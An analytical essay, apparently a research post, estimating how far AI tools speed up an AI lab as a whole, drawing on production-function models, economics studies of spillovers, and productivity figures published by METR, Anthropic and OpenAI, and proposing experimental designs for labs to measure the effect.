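NormalCorp resembles a future AI company. AutomatedCorp does 50 years of work in one calendar year, which is equivalent to thinking 50 times as fast, so it represents the same company once AI does all its research. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by a roughly similar amount in the opposite direction. The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. If so, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best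 guess is 20 times. A lower estimate would need a reason why losing labour slows progress much more than gaining labour speeds it up.

The best reply comes from a commenter, who argues that AI companies have adapted their methods to the compute they have per researcher. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way of using them. Part of its trouble would come from that sudden mismatch, and AutomatedCorp would have no corresponding gain. A fairer comparison would be a company that had always had slow researchers and had developed methods to suit them, such as much more automated experimentation. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but it's hard to guess by how much.

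The constant-elasticity formula supports this reply. At σ = 1, cutting labour to a hundredth makes a lab ten times slower, and multiplying it by a hundred makes it ten times faster. At σ = 0.5, the same cut makes the lab about 50 times slower, but the same increase makes it only twice as fast. So the intuition that SlowCorp would do terribly is compatible with either value of σ.

The post's author anticipates this with the example of a wheat farm, where losing most of the water would do far more harm than a large surplus would do good. The author doubts that AI has the same asymmetry, again because research has continued through such large changes in compute. Readers replied, as in the discussion of Davidson's post, that the number of near-frontier experiments may be what matters.

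### What AI researchers expect

Forethought interviewed five researchers about a similar scenario, in which 30 fast-thinking digital copies replace each employee and compute for experiments keeps growing at its recent rate. The interviewers asked each researcher to choose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimate how much faster such a company would have finished it. They then asked how long the company would need to make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of ordinary progress.

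Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. Their estimates still differed widely:

| Researcher | Speedup of own project | Speedup of overall progress | Speedup of experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | more than from removing all bugs, which would be 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 20 | 10 times |
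| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 to 10 | 15 to 20% |

The last column shows the same disagreement about small experiments. Researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain from them and also gave the highest estimate of overall progress, while Researcher 1 expected almost none and gave the lowest. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, and the interviewers thought their sample best represented researchers who already expected fairly rapid progress.

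Forethought's overall range for the speedup runs from 2 to 20. With 900 times the labour and equal weights, those speedups correspond to σ of about 0.5 and 0.93. This conversion is rough because it treats faster thinking as equivalent to having more people. If tools only double a lab's labour, the same two values of σ imply speedups of 1.33 and 1.41. Researchers could therefore disagree tenfold about full automation and still make nearly the same forecast for a lab with today's tools.

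### The weight on labour

All these calculations gave labour and compute equal weights. For a doubling of labour, that assumption matters more than the choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1:

| Weight on labour (a) | Labour doubles, σ = 1 | Labour doubles, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 7.6 |
| 1/2 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 32 |
| 2/3 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 243 |

The ceiling of about 30 also depends heavily on equal weights. If labour's weight is one third and ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is below the minimum of ten that Davidson considers plausible. With the same weight, the ceiling rises quickly as ρ approaches 0, reaching about 58 at ρ = −0.1.

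A lab's spending can help estimate the weight a. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. That would put a at about one third, a little below the 0.41 implied by the survey of OpenAI's researchers. But labs may not have found the cheapest mix of inputs, and spending data are incomplete. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staff costs from Anthropic's other expenses.

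METR (2026) guessed in July that a company's overall research pace would double once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. At σ = 1, that corresponds to a labour weight of 0.55. If the weight were only one third, with σ still at 1, researchers would have to become eight times as productive to double the lab's pace. If σ were also as low as 0.5, the speedup could never exceed 1.5, however productive the researchers became.

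## What happened when other programmes were extended to everyone

Formulas can show how far a comparison of teams with and without an AI tool might miss the whole-lab effect, but not how large such errors are in practice. For some programmes outside AI, economists have estimated both the effect on the people reached and a fuller effect that takes everyone else into account. The first estimate was too high for job-placement help in France, fees on Airbnb, and college subsidies in the United States. It was too low for cash transfers in Kenya, because households that received nothing gained about as much as those that received the money.

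### Competing for the same jobs and guests

A job-placement service may help one job seeker fill a vacancy that another would otherwise have filled, an effect economists call displacement. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, measured it in an experiment with young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. For each market, they randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers to assign to the programme (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose which ones to assign.

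An ordinary trial makes only the second draw. An invented example shows what the first adds. Suppose 20% of job seekers find stable work in markets without the programme. In markets where half of job seekers get help, 23% of those with help and 18% of those without it find stable work. An ordinary trial in these half-treated markets would measure a gain of five percentage points. Compared with the markets without the programme, though, people with help gained only three points and the others lost two, so the average job seeker gained half a point.

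The actual results followed this pattern. Eight months later, job seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have stable work than the rest. But the gains were temporary, and seem to have come partly from taking jobs that other eligible job seekers would otherwise have got. Crepon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit. Displacement was worst in weak labour markets and where educated job seekers competed mainly with each other.

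A lab can meet both of those conditions. A lab with a long queue has few chips for each experiment, much as a weak labour market has few vacancies for each job seeker. Teams that need the same chips or reviewers also get in each other's way more than teams with different needs.

The comparison is weaker on who benefits most from the scarce resource. If two job seekers are equally suited to a job, total employment is the same whichever of them gets it. But a team with agents may get more out of a chip than a team without them, so moving chips to teams with agents can raise the lab's total output even while some teams lose. The French markets are most like the lab with fixed proportions, where faster teams take chips from slower ones and total output stays the same.

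People can also compete without knowing that a programme exists. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, studied this on Airbnb, a website where hosts rent homes to guests. For six days in March 2019, about half the listings in their experiment carried a higher guest fee than usual and the rest a lower one. A guest who sees both kinds may well book the cheaper one. The higher fee then seems to reduce bookings more than it would if every listing charged it, because guests would have no lower-fee listing to switch to.

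To measure the error, the researchers ran two experiments at once on about 2.6 million listings. They grouped listings that the same guests tended to view into clusters of up to 1,000. In a quarter of the clusters, they randomized the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, they gave all the experiment's listings in a cluster the same fee, so that most of a guest's options would change together.

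Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when the researchers randomised individual listings, but by only 0.277 when they randomised clusters of listings. They multiplied all bookings by an undisclosed constant to protect Airbnb's data, so only the ratio of the two figures is meaningful. About 20% of the first estimate came from interference, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so randomising individual listings overstated the effect by about 25%. The true error is probably larger, since guests also compare listings in different clusters. Holtz and colleagues cite earlier work on online marketplaces that found overstatements of up to 100%.

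The hosts probably had little to do with this, since only about 21% of them looked at any competing listing in their area in the month before the experiment. Guests are the more likely link, because they choose between listings even when the owners never look at each other's prices. Similarly, a team can lose chips to another team without knowing which tools that team uses.

Scarcity seems to have mattered here too, although the evidence is weak. The estimated bias was 29% in areas with few searches per available night and 12% in areas with many, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where nearly every home gets booked anyway, a host with a lower fee can gain few extra bookings. Displacement should likewise be smaller in a lab with idle chips than in one with a long queue for them.

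### Wages that fall as more people enrol

The gap was far larger in a study of college tuition. Researchers usually estimate the effect of a subsidy by comparing people in places with different tuition fees, then apply the result to a national subsidy. *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) points out that a national subsidy would also change wages. It uses a model of the American economy in the mid-1980s to simulate an extra $500 subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax.

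The subsidy raises college attendance in the model by 5.3% if wages are held fixed, but by only 0.46% if wages can adjust. About 45% of people in the model attend college without the subsidy, so that share rises to about 47% in the first case and hardly changes in the second. When wages can adjust, the pay advantage of a degree shrinks as more people graduate. Prospective students foresee this, and most of those whom the subsidy would have attracted do not enrol.

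Both figures come from simulations, so they show how large the gap could be, not how large it has been in any real programme. If people in the model do not foresee the change in wages, the short-run rise in enrolment is much closer to the fixed-wage figure. An evaluation soon after such a subsidy began could therefore miss most of the adjustment, just as a lab that compared its teams before the next compute budget would miss the reallocation of chips.

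Labs have similar diminishing returns, because research labour becomes less valuable as it becomes more plentiful relative to compute. But the elevenfold gap is a poor guide to the size of the error in a lab. A slightly smaller pay advantage can put off many students who were undecided about college, whereas a team whose agents turn out slightly less useful than it hoped will probably keep using them and still get most of the benefit.

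The simulation is more useful as a warning about baselines. Heckman and colleagues also simulated a $5,000 subsidy, large enough to change wages noticeably. People who don't attend college with or without the subsidy earn more under it, because workers without degrees have become scarcer. People who attend either way earn less, before counting the subsidy, because graduates have become more common and taxes have risen. Neither group changed its behaviour, but an analyst who used either to estimate the background trend in wages would count an effect of the subsidy as part of that trend. Teams without AI tools are an equally poor baseline if they have lost chips or gained code since the rollout began.

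The study also compares a world in which everyone attends college with one in which nobody does. At fixed wages, college raises the earnings of people with ten years' work experience by about 32%. When wages can adjust, the model puts the difference at roughly sixfold, so the fixed-wage figure is much too low here. But the sixfold figure depends on how productive the model assumes the first graduate would be in an economy with no others. Forecasting a lab's output is easier because labs worked without AI tools until recently and have some record of what they produced, though forecasters must still guess the output of a fully equipped lab.

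### Spending that reached other people

In Kenya, people outside the programme benefited. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied the charity GiveDirectly's payments of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a rural area with 653 villages. The researchers randomly decided whether one third or two thirds of the villages in each group would receive payments, then chose those villages at random. GiveDirectly paid every household there that had a thatched roof, which it used as its test for poverty. In villages where households were paid, the payments were worth over 15% of a year's local economic output at their peak.

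The researchers surveyed most households between one and two years after the payments were due to begin. They first compared treated villages with untreated ones. They then estimated a total effect that also counted money paid to nearby villages:

| Outcome | Treated compared with untreated villages | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by households that received cash | +11.6% | +13.4% |
| Spending by households that did not | – | +13% |
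| Revenue of businesses in treated villages | about zero | +65% |
| Revenue of businesses in untreated villages | – | +48% |

Business revenue rose by about half or more both in villages that received cash and in villages that didn't. The villages were close together, with seven others within two kilometres of the average household, so businesses in untreated villages also benefited from the extra spending. Comparing businesses in the two groups alone would have suggested that the cash did nothing for them.

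Annual income in households that received no payments rose by $225, of which $183 came from wages. Businesses sold more and paid their workers more, and those workers then had more to spend. Gifts from neighbours do not explain the gain, since these households received only about $9 a year more from other households, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. (These amounts, unlike the $1,000 payments, are adjusted for Kenya's lower prices.)

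A local multiplier measures the total effect of this process as the rise in local economic activity per dollar given. Egger and colleagues estimate it at 2.6 when they add up spending and 2.5 when they add up income. Simple arithmetic shows how one dollar can have such a large effect. The researchers estimate that recipients spent about 76 cents of each dollar on what local people produced. If the people who earned those 76 cents spent the same fraction locally, they added another 58 cents, and so on:

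0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

The survey-based estimates are lower than 3.2. They are also imprecise for the first months after the payments, when much of the spending probably happened, because few surveys were done then.

Extra spending can raise output only if businesses can serve more customers. If they had all been working at full capacity, it would have raised prices instead. But average prices rose by only 0.1%, and by less than 1% even when the payments were largest. The researchers suggest that many businesses had spare time, though they call this idea speculative. The typical shop or workshop was staffed only by its owner, and the average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without buying another mill.

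Gains can spread in a similar way when a lab's teams share code, and a comparison between teams can miss them for the same reason. Spare capacity is harder to find in a lab, though. Reviewers who are busy 40% of the time could take on more work, as the mill owner did, but chips with a backlog of experiments could not run more.

The cash also came from donors outside the area, so nobody in the villages had to give anything up to fund it. The tuition subsidy was different because, in the model, taxes on the same economy paid for it. AI agents that run on a lab's existing chips are closer to the tuition subsidy, since they use compute that could have gone to experiments. If investors buy a lab extra chips because of its agents, the lab is more like the Kenyan villages.

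### What decides the direction of the error

Holtz and colleagues use a simple equation that shows why the error can go either way. Write Z_i = 1 if unit i gets the treatment and 0 if it does not, and ρ_i for the share of its neighbours or competitors that get it. Then

Y_i = α + β·Z_i + γ·ρ_i + noise

where β is the effect of a unit's own treatment and γ is the effect of treating all the others. If a large trial assigns treatment at random to individual units, the treated and untreated units have about the same share of treated neighbours. The γ term then cancels out of the comparison, and the trial measures β. Going from no treatment to full treatment changes both Z_i and ρ_i from 0 to 1, so its effect is β + γ.

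The trial therefore understates the full effect if β and γ have the same sign, and overstates it if γ has the opposite sign and is smaller in magnitude. On Airbnb, higher fees reduced a listing's own bookings (β was about −0.345) and increased its competitors' bookings (γ was at least 0.068). In France, β was positive and γ negative. In Kenya, both were positive for household spending, and γ accounted for most of the effect on business revenue.

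In these cases, γ seems to depend on whether the people or businesses involved needed more of something in fixed supply. Job seekers in weak labour markets competed for a limited number of vacancies, so one person's success made another's less likely. Kenyan shopkeepers had time to serve more customers, so one household's spending could raise another's income. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but their results fit the models of chips, reviewers and shared code in the earlier sections.

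In a lab, competition for chips and reviewers lowers γ, while shared code and findings raise it, so evidence of only one of these effects is not enough to determine whether γ is positive or negative.

The equation also assumes that γ is the same at every treated share, which is doubtful in a lab. In the example with one review queue, teams with tools hardly affect other teams' finished work until the reviewers run out of time. In Kenya, the effects on household spending and business revenue looked roughly proportional to the amount of cash, but even in the high-share areas only two thirds of villages received payments. Much larger payments might have kept every mill owner busy all day, and prices would then have risen more. Of the three experiments, only the French one included local markets in which every eligible person was assigned to the programme.

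### Managers instead of prices

A lab's managers decide which teams get chips, whereas most markets ration scarce goods with prices, so displacement in a lab is partly a matter of policy. The French researchers could not reserve vacancies for job seekers who got no help, but a lab can reserve chips for teams without tools, and can reverse that decision halfway through a trial. Economists can study how a market responded to many past price changes, but a lab can change its rules for dividing compute in one meeting. In August 2026, OpenAI rapidly shifted chips away from its Astra model after a change in its security rules.

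Managers may also be slower to notice scarcity. When more businesses want chips, the rental price rises, which discourages the least valuable uses and encourages suppliers to expand. In the square-root lab, the shadow price of compute rises from 0.50 to 0.71 as the tools spread, but teams aren't charged for the compute they use. Managers have to infer the change from longer queues or complaints. Until they act, teams have little reason to cancel an experiment that is worth less than the next one in the queue.

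The four cases are still relevant to labs, because prices explain less of their results than one might expect. In France and on Airbnb, people lost out when someone else got the job or the guest, which can happen even if wages and nightly rates stay the same. In Kenya, prices hardly moved. Only in the tuition model does one person's choice affect another's outcome mainly through a price, the wage of graduates.

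A lab's managers can also calculate a price without charging it. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2023) considers online marketplaces where the platform itself matches supply with demand, and proposes ways to get meaningful estimates from an ordinary randomised trial despite interference. A simple version of the idea for a lab is to subtract the value of the chips each team uses from its output. The following original calculation does this for the square-root lab at half rollout, where the shadow price is 0.61:

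| | Team with tools | Team without tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Compute used | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Value of that compute | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Output minus value of compute | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Before the correction, a team with tools produces 0.82 more than a team without them. But it also uses 0.67 more units of compute, which would have added about 0.41 to output elsewhere in the lab. Subtracting that lost output leaves 0.41, which matches the gain per team from a full rollout, from 1.00 to 1.41. The lab has to use the difference in output between the teams rather than the ratio, because the ratio is 2.0 both before and after the correction.

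The match is so close partly because the calculation uses the halfway point of the rollout. The corrected difference is 0.48 when one team in ten has the tools and 0.36 when nine do, because each additional team adds less than the one before. Both are still much closer to 0.41 than the uncorrected differences, 0.95 and 0.73. The correction leaves out the benefits of shared code, and it works only if managers already send chips where they add most.

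The main difficulty is finding the shadow price. A lab can look up what a cloud provider charges for an hour on a chip, but if its own chips are scarce, an extra hour may be worth far more to its research. To find out how much more, the lab would have to estimate what its teams could have discovered with the extra chip time.

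## What AI companies' figures show about whole labs

AI companies and outside researchers have published many figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Most describe how much more one person gets done or how much work a company gets through. Only a few describe how fast a company's models improve, which is the measure closest to the whole-lab effect. Companies also choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

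### How much more one person gets done

The best-known randomised trial is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's help by about 40 percentage points on average, so they typically thought it had saved them time.

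METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks both probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helps most.

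Looking only at those tasks causes the opposite error. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code. The author calls this a soft upper bound on their overall gain. If a tenfold speedup applies to work that used to fill a third of someone's week, the whole week's work takes 70% as long as before, an overall speedup of about 1.4 times.

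Surveys can cover all of a person's work, but they rely on guesses. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

An invented example shows how one person could honestly give both answers. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI, she does the same work in 25 hours and spends the other 15 on dashboards and tidying that would have taken 75 hours by hand. She now does 115 hours' worth of manual work in 40 hours, so she is about 2.9 times as fast. But if an hour of manual work on the extras is worth only 40% as much as an hour on the main project, her week's output is worth 70 hours of main-project work, or 1.75 times what it was before.

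Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

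The largest well-known self-reported gain comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published assessment of the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the poll behind it, which covered 130 employees in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work they would not otherwise have done, such as dashboards and tidying, but METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count it regardless. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

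Even if the fourfold figure were exactly right, it would describe one person's output, not the lab's. In one of METR's questions, respondents estimate how many copies of themselves, without AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. This is close to a definition of the labour multiplier, g. But respondents have to imagine losing AI while their colleagues keep it, so even an accurate answer would be a partial equilibrium estimate, with chips, reviewers and shared code roughly as they are now.

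### How much work gets done

Companies can count work more reliably than employees can estimate their own productivity. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

One of Anthropic's examples shows why counting work can mislead. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic also says nobody would have done it without AI, so it presumably wasn't worth four years of an engineer's time. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate their value.

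OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent runtime was still below total human labour. If a workday is eight hours, 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The comparison measures runtime rather than output, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as more than three days of research output for every day that human researchers work.

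How much research that represents depends on how much useful work an agent does in an hour. OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would trade for their agents implied a labour multiplier of about 1.67. If the survey and the runtime figure described the same period, 3.1 agent-workdays would add the equivalent of 0.67 of a human workday, so an agent-workday would be worth about a fifth of a researcher's. Agent use was growing fast, so the survey and the runtime figure may not match closely, but this rough comparison shows how far runtime can exceed useful labour.

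The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code. OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record, but its compute was also growing, so the figure doesn't show how much agents would increase experimentation with a fixed stock of chips. It also counts large and small experiments equally, so a shift towards smaller runs could raise it.

Agents still need help with longer tasks. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks its researchers had delegated to agents. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of agents' output. But agents are apparently good at troubleshooting. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers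 with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI expects its overall pace to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Suppose 80% of a researcher's work is easy to automate and 20% is judgement. If agents do the first part eight times as fast, the whole job takes 30% of its former time, so the researcher works 3.3 times as fast. Judgement now takes up two thirds of the researcher's time. If the agents then double their speed, the researcher becomes only 20% faster.

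Anthropic reports the same problem. As its engineers merged more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and employees came up with far more ideas and projects than the company could pursue.

### How fast the lab progresses

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic has not found full autonomy in any area it measured.

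The index doesn't measure speed, so very different speedups would fit the same numbers. Suppose people save 90% of their time on the 26% of work that Claude leads and none on the least automated 10%. Claude collaborates on the remaining 64%. If people save half their time there, the same work takes 45% of the original human time, which makes them 2.2 times as fast. If they save only 10% because Claude needs close supervision, they are 1.4 times as fast. Either would be a gain in labour, and the lab would still need chips for its experiments.

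Anthropic also assessed its own acceleration in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It concluded that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Claude could lead a growing share of tasks without crossing this threshold, because someone still has to choose the tasks, supervise the work and find compute for it. Anthropic's conclusion does not measure the speedup, and AI could have made the company considerably faster without reaching the threshold.

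METR estimates that Anthropic as a whole is moving at roughly twice its previous pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, as METR tentatively suggests, AI alone would have taken it from 1 to 1.8. This is the closest figure here to the whole-lab effect, but it depends on an uncertain judgement about what would have happened without AI. METR's range for the company's pace, from 1.1 to 2.9, also includes both a barely noticeable gain and a very large one.

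### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better models speed up research, which produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if a lab stopped adding people and chips. Their three-step calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for a model's capabilities.

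A model that scores one point higher on the index first raises research effort by some fraction x. Research effort here combines researchers, AI agents and experimental compute.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled each year while the compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of three each year. From this they infer that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.

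Finally, better algorithms make models more capable. Capabilities on the index rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. One extra point of capability therefore leads to about 6.5x further points. The acceleration sustains itself if 6.5x is greater than 1, so x must exceed about 0.15, or 15% more research effort per point.

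To see whether labs are near this threshold, the authors compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. For Opus 4.8, the authors use the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll, although the poll was about Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9% a point, which would be below the threshold even if the poll were accurate. At 15% a point, the gain over 16 points would have been more than ninefold.

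The 9% is also generous because it treats a gain in labour productivity as an equal gain in research effort. The authors expect research output to rise by less, since labour is only one of the inputs. With the Cobb-Douglas function and fixed compute, a labour multiplier of g raises research effort by only g^a. The following original calculation applies this to their figures:

| Labour multiplier over 16 points | Weight on labour (a) | Rise in research effort | Gain per point | Further points from each point |
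|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4.0 times | 9.1% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.0 times | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.3 times | 1.5% | 0.09 |

The first row is the paper's calculation. If labour's weight is about a third, as salary costs suggest, the third row is more realistic, and the feedback is about a fifth as strong as it would need to be.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, 1% more effort makes algorithms about 2.1% more efficient, and the threshold drops to about 7%. A gain of 9% a point would exceed that, but one of 4.4% would not. The threshold could also be higher than 15%, because OpenAI's rapid growth in coding inference suggests that research effort may now be growing faster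 than threefold a year. If algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, each unit of effort achieves less, which raises the threshold.

Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by only 1.3 over the first eight points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last eight. The recent gain would then be about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns to capability are probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose".

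### Why the figures differ

The published gains range from a few percent to eightfold. They measure different things, and few of them hold compute fixed:

| Figure | Who measured it | Comparison | Was compute fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% or 18% less time per task | METR | the same developers' tasks without AI | developers had no shared compute pool |
| 1.4 to 2 times the value | METR, from self-reports | respondents' guesses about working without AI | left to the respondent |
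| 4 times the output | Anthropic, from self-reports | respondents' guesses about working without AI | left to the respondent |
| 8 times the merged code per engineer | Anthropic | the company in 2024 | no |
| Record experiments per active experimenter | OpenAI | earlier months, from January 2025 | no |
| About 2 times the pace of progress | METR | Anthropic's previous pace | no |

The individual and lab-wide figures differ partly because they are defined differently. The poll asked Anthropic's staff to compare themselves with people who had no AI, whereas METR compared the company with its own past, when it may already have had some help from AI. If earlier tools had made staff 1.3 times as productive, a fourfold gain over working without AI would be a 3.1-fold gain over that earlier period.

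Self-reports are probably too high as well. Developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged AI's effect, and Anthropic cites METR's research in explaining why its own poll may be biased. The size of the error is harder to estimate now because the tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, and people who wrongly thought AI was saving them time then may be closer to the truth today.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR (2026) recommended larger samples and better-framed questions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that became available after the model's release.

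A third explanation is that productivity gains take time to affect a lab's progress. A better training method may take months to reach a finished model, and the economist Daron Acemoglu has argued in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require organisational adjustment, complementary investment and training. But a delay of a few months would explain only a modest part of the gap. METR's respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. If the gain grew steadily, it was about 1.6 times halfway through that year. A lab whose progress lagged six months behind its staff's productivity would therefore show the effect of a 1.6-fold gain in March 2026 instead of a twofold one.

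Bottlenecks could explain much more. Both companies describe them, and they would reduce the lab-wide figure even if every self-report were accurate and there were no delay. With fixed compute and σ = 1, the speedup of the whole lab would be:

| Labour multiplier | Lab speedup if a = 1/3 | Lab speedup if a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (low end of METR's survey medians) | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 2 (high end of METR's survey medians) | 1.26 | 1.46 |
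| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 1.59 | 2.14 |

METR's July guess about what it would take to double a company's pace implies the weight of 0.55. With either weight, a shortage of compute alone could reduce a fourfold individual gain to about twofold or less, even if no one exaggerated.

These figures are not enough to distinguish the effect of bottlenecks from that of exaggeration. If AI has made Anthropic 1.8 times as fast, a weight of 0.55 would imply a labour multiplier of about 2.9, so staff would have overestimated their gain in the poll. A weight of one third would imply a multiplier of 5.8, so they would have underestimated it. METR's estimate has a wide range, which makes both explanations even harder to rule out.

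## How a lab could measure the whole-lab effect

An AI lab could measure its own speedup far better than outsiders can infer it from published figures, because it decides who gets the tools and which teams get chips. Online marketplaces face a similar problem when they test a change on some of their users, and much of this section borrows their methods. A lab could reserve compute for each group of teams, or give the tools to a larger share of some parts of the company than of others. It could also switch the tools on and off for everyone, charge teams for the compute they use, or track total output as the rollout widens.

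The numbers for the example lab are again original calculations. Ten equal teams share ten units of compute, and the tools double effective labour. Each team's output is the square root of the product of its labour and compute. When compute moves freely between teams, the team contrast is 2.0. The correct whole-lab effect is 1.41, or 1.26 if the agents use 0.2 units of compute per team.

### Reserving compute for each group

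*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes a method that LinkedIn researchers developed for online advertising. In one of its examples, an advertiser already spends its whole budget of $100, so a better way of choosing which members see the adverts cannot raise that spending. But if the website tries it on half its members, the advertiser spends more of the $100 on them, and the trial shows a gain in revenue that would disappear in a full rollout.

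The remedy is to split the market before the trial starts:

1. Divide the members into two groups at random.
2. Divide each advertiser's budget in the same proportion, so that $100 becomes two budgets of $50.
3. Run a separate copy of each advertising campaign for each group, with no access to the other copy's budget.
4. Introduce the change for one group only.

The trial then compares two small markets, one with the change and one without it. Liu and colleagues report that ignoring the competition for budgets typically led to "one to two times overestimation" of the effect.

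A lab would choose five teams at random to get the tools. It would reserve five units of compute and half the reviewers' time for those teams, and the rest for the other five. Chips could still move between teams within a group. Teams with the tools would average one unit of compute and produce an average of 1.41, teams without them would produce an average of 1.00, and the contrast would be 1.41. To bring the contrast down to the correct 1.26, the lab would have to count the agents' inference against the compute of the group that used it, as with quotas for single teams.

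Splitting the reviewers also corrects the estimate in the review example, where each team submitted 0.7 items a day, the tools doubled that, and reviewers could handle ten items a day for the whole lab. If each group gets five reviews a day, the teams without tools finish all 3.5 of their items, while the teams with tools submit seven and finish five. The ratio of finished work is 1.43, which is also the most that a full rollout could multiply the lab's finished work.

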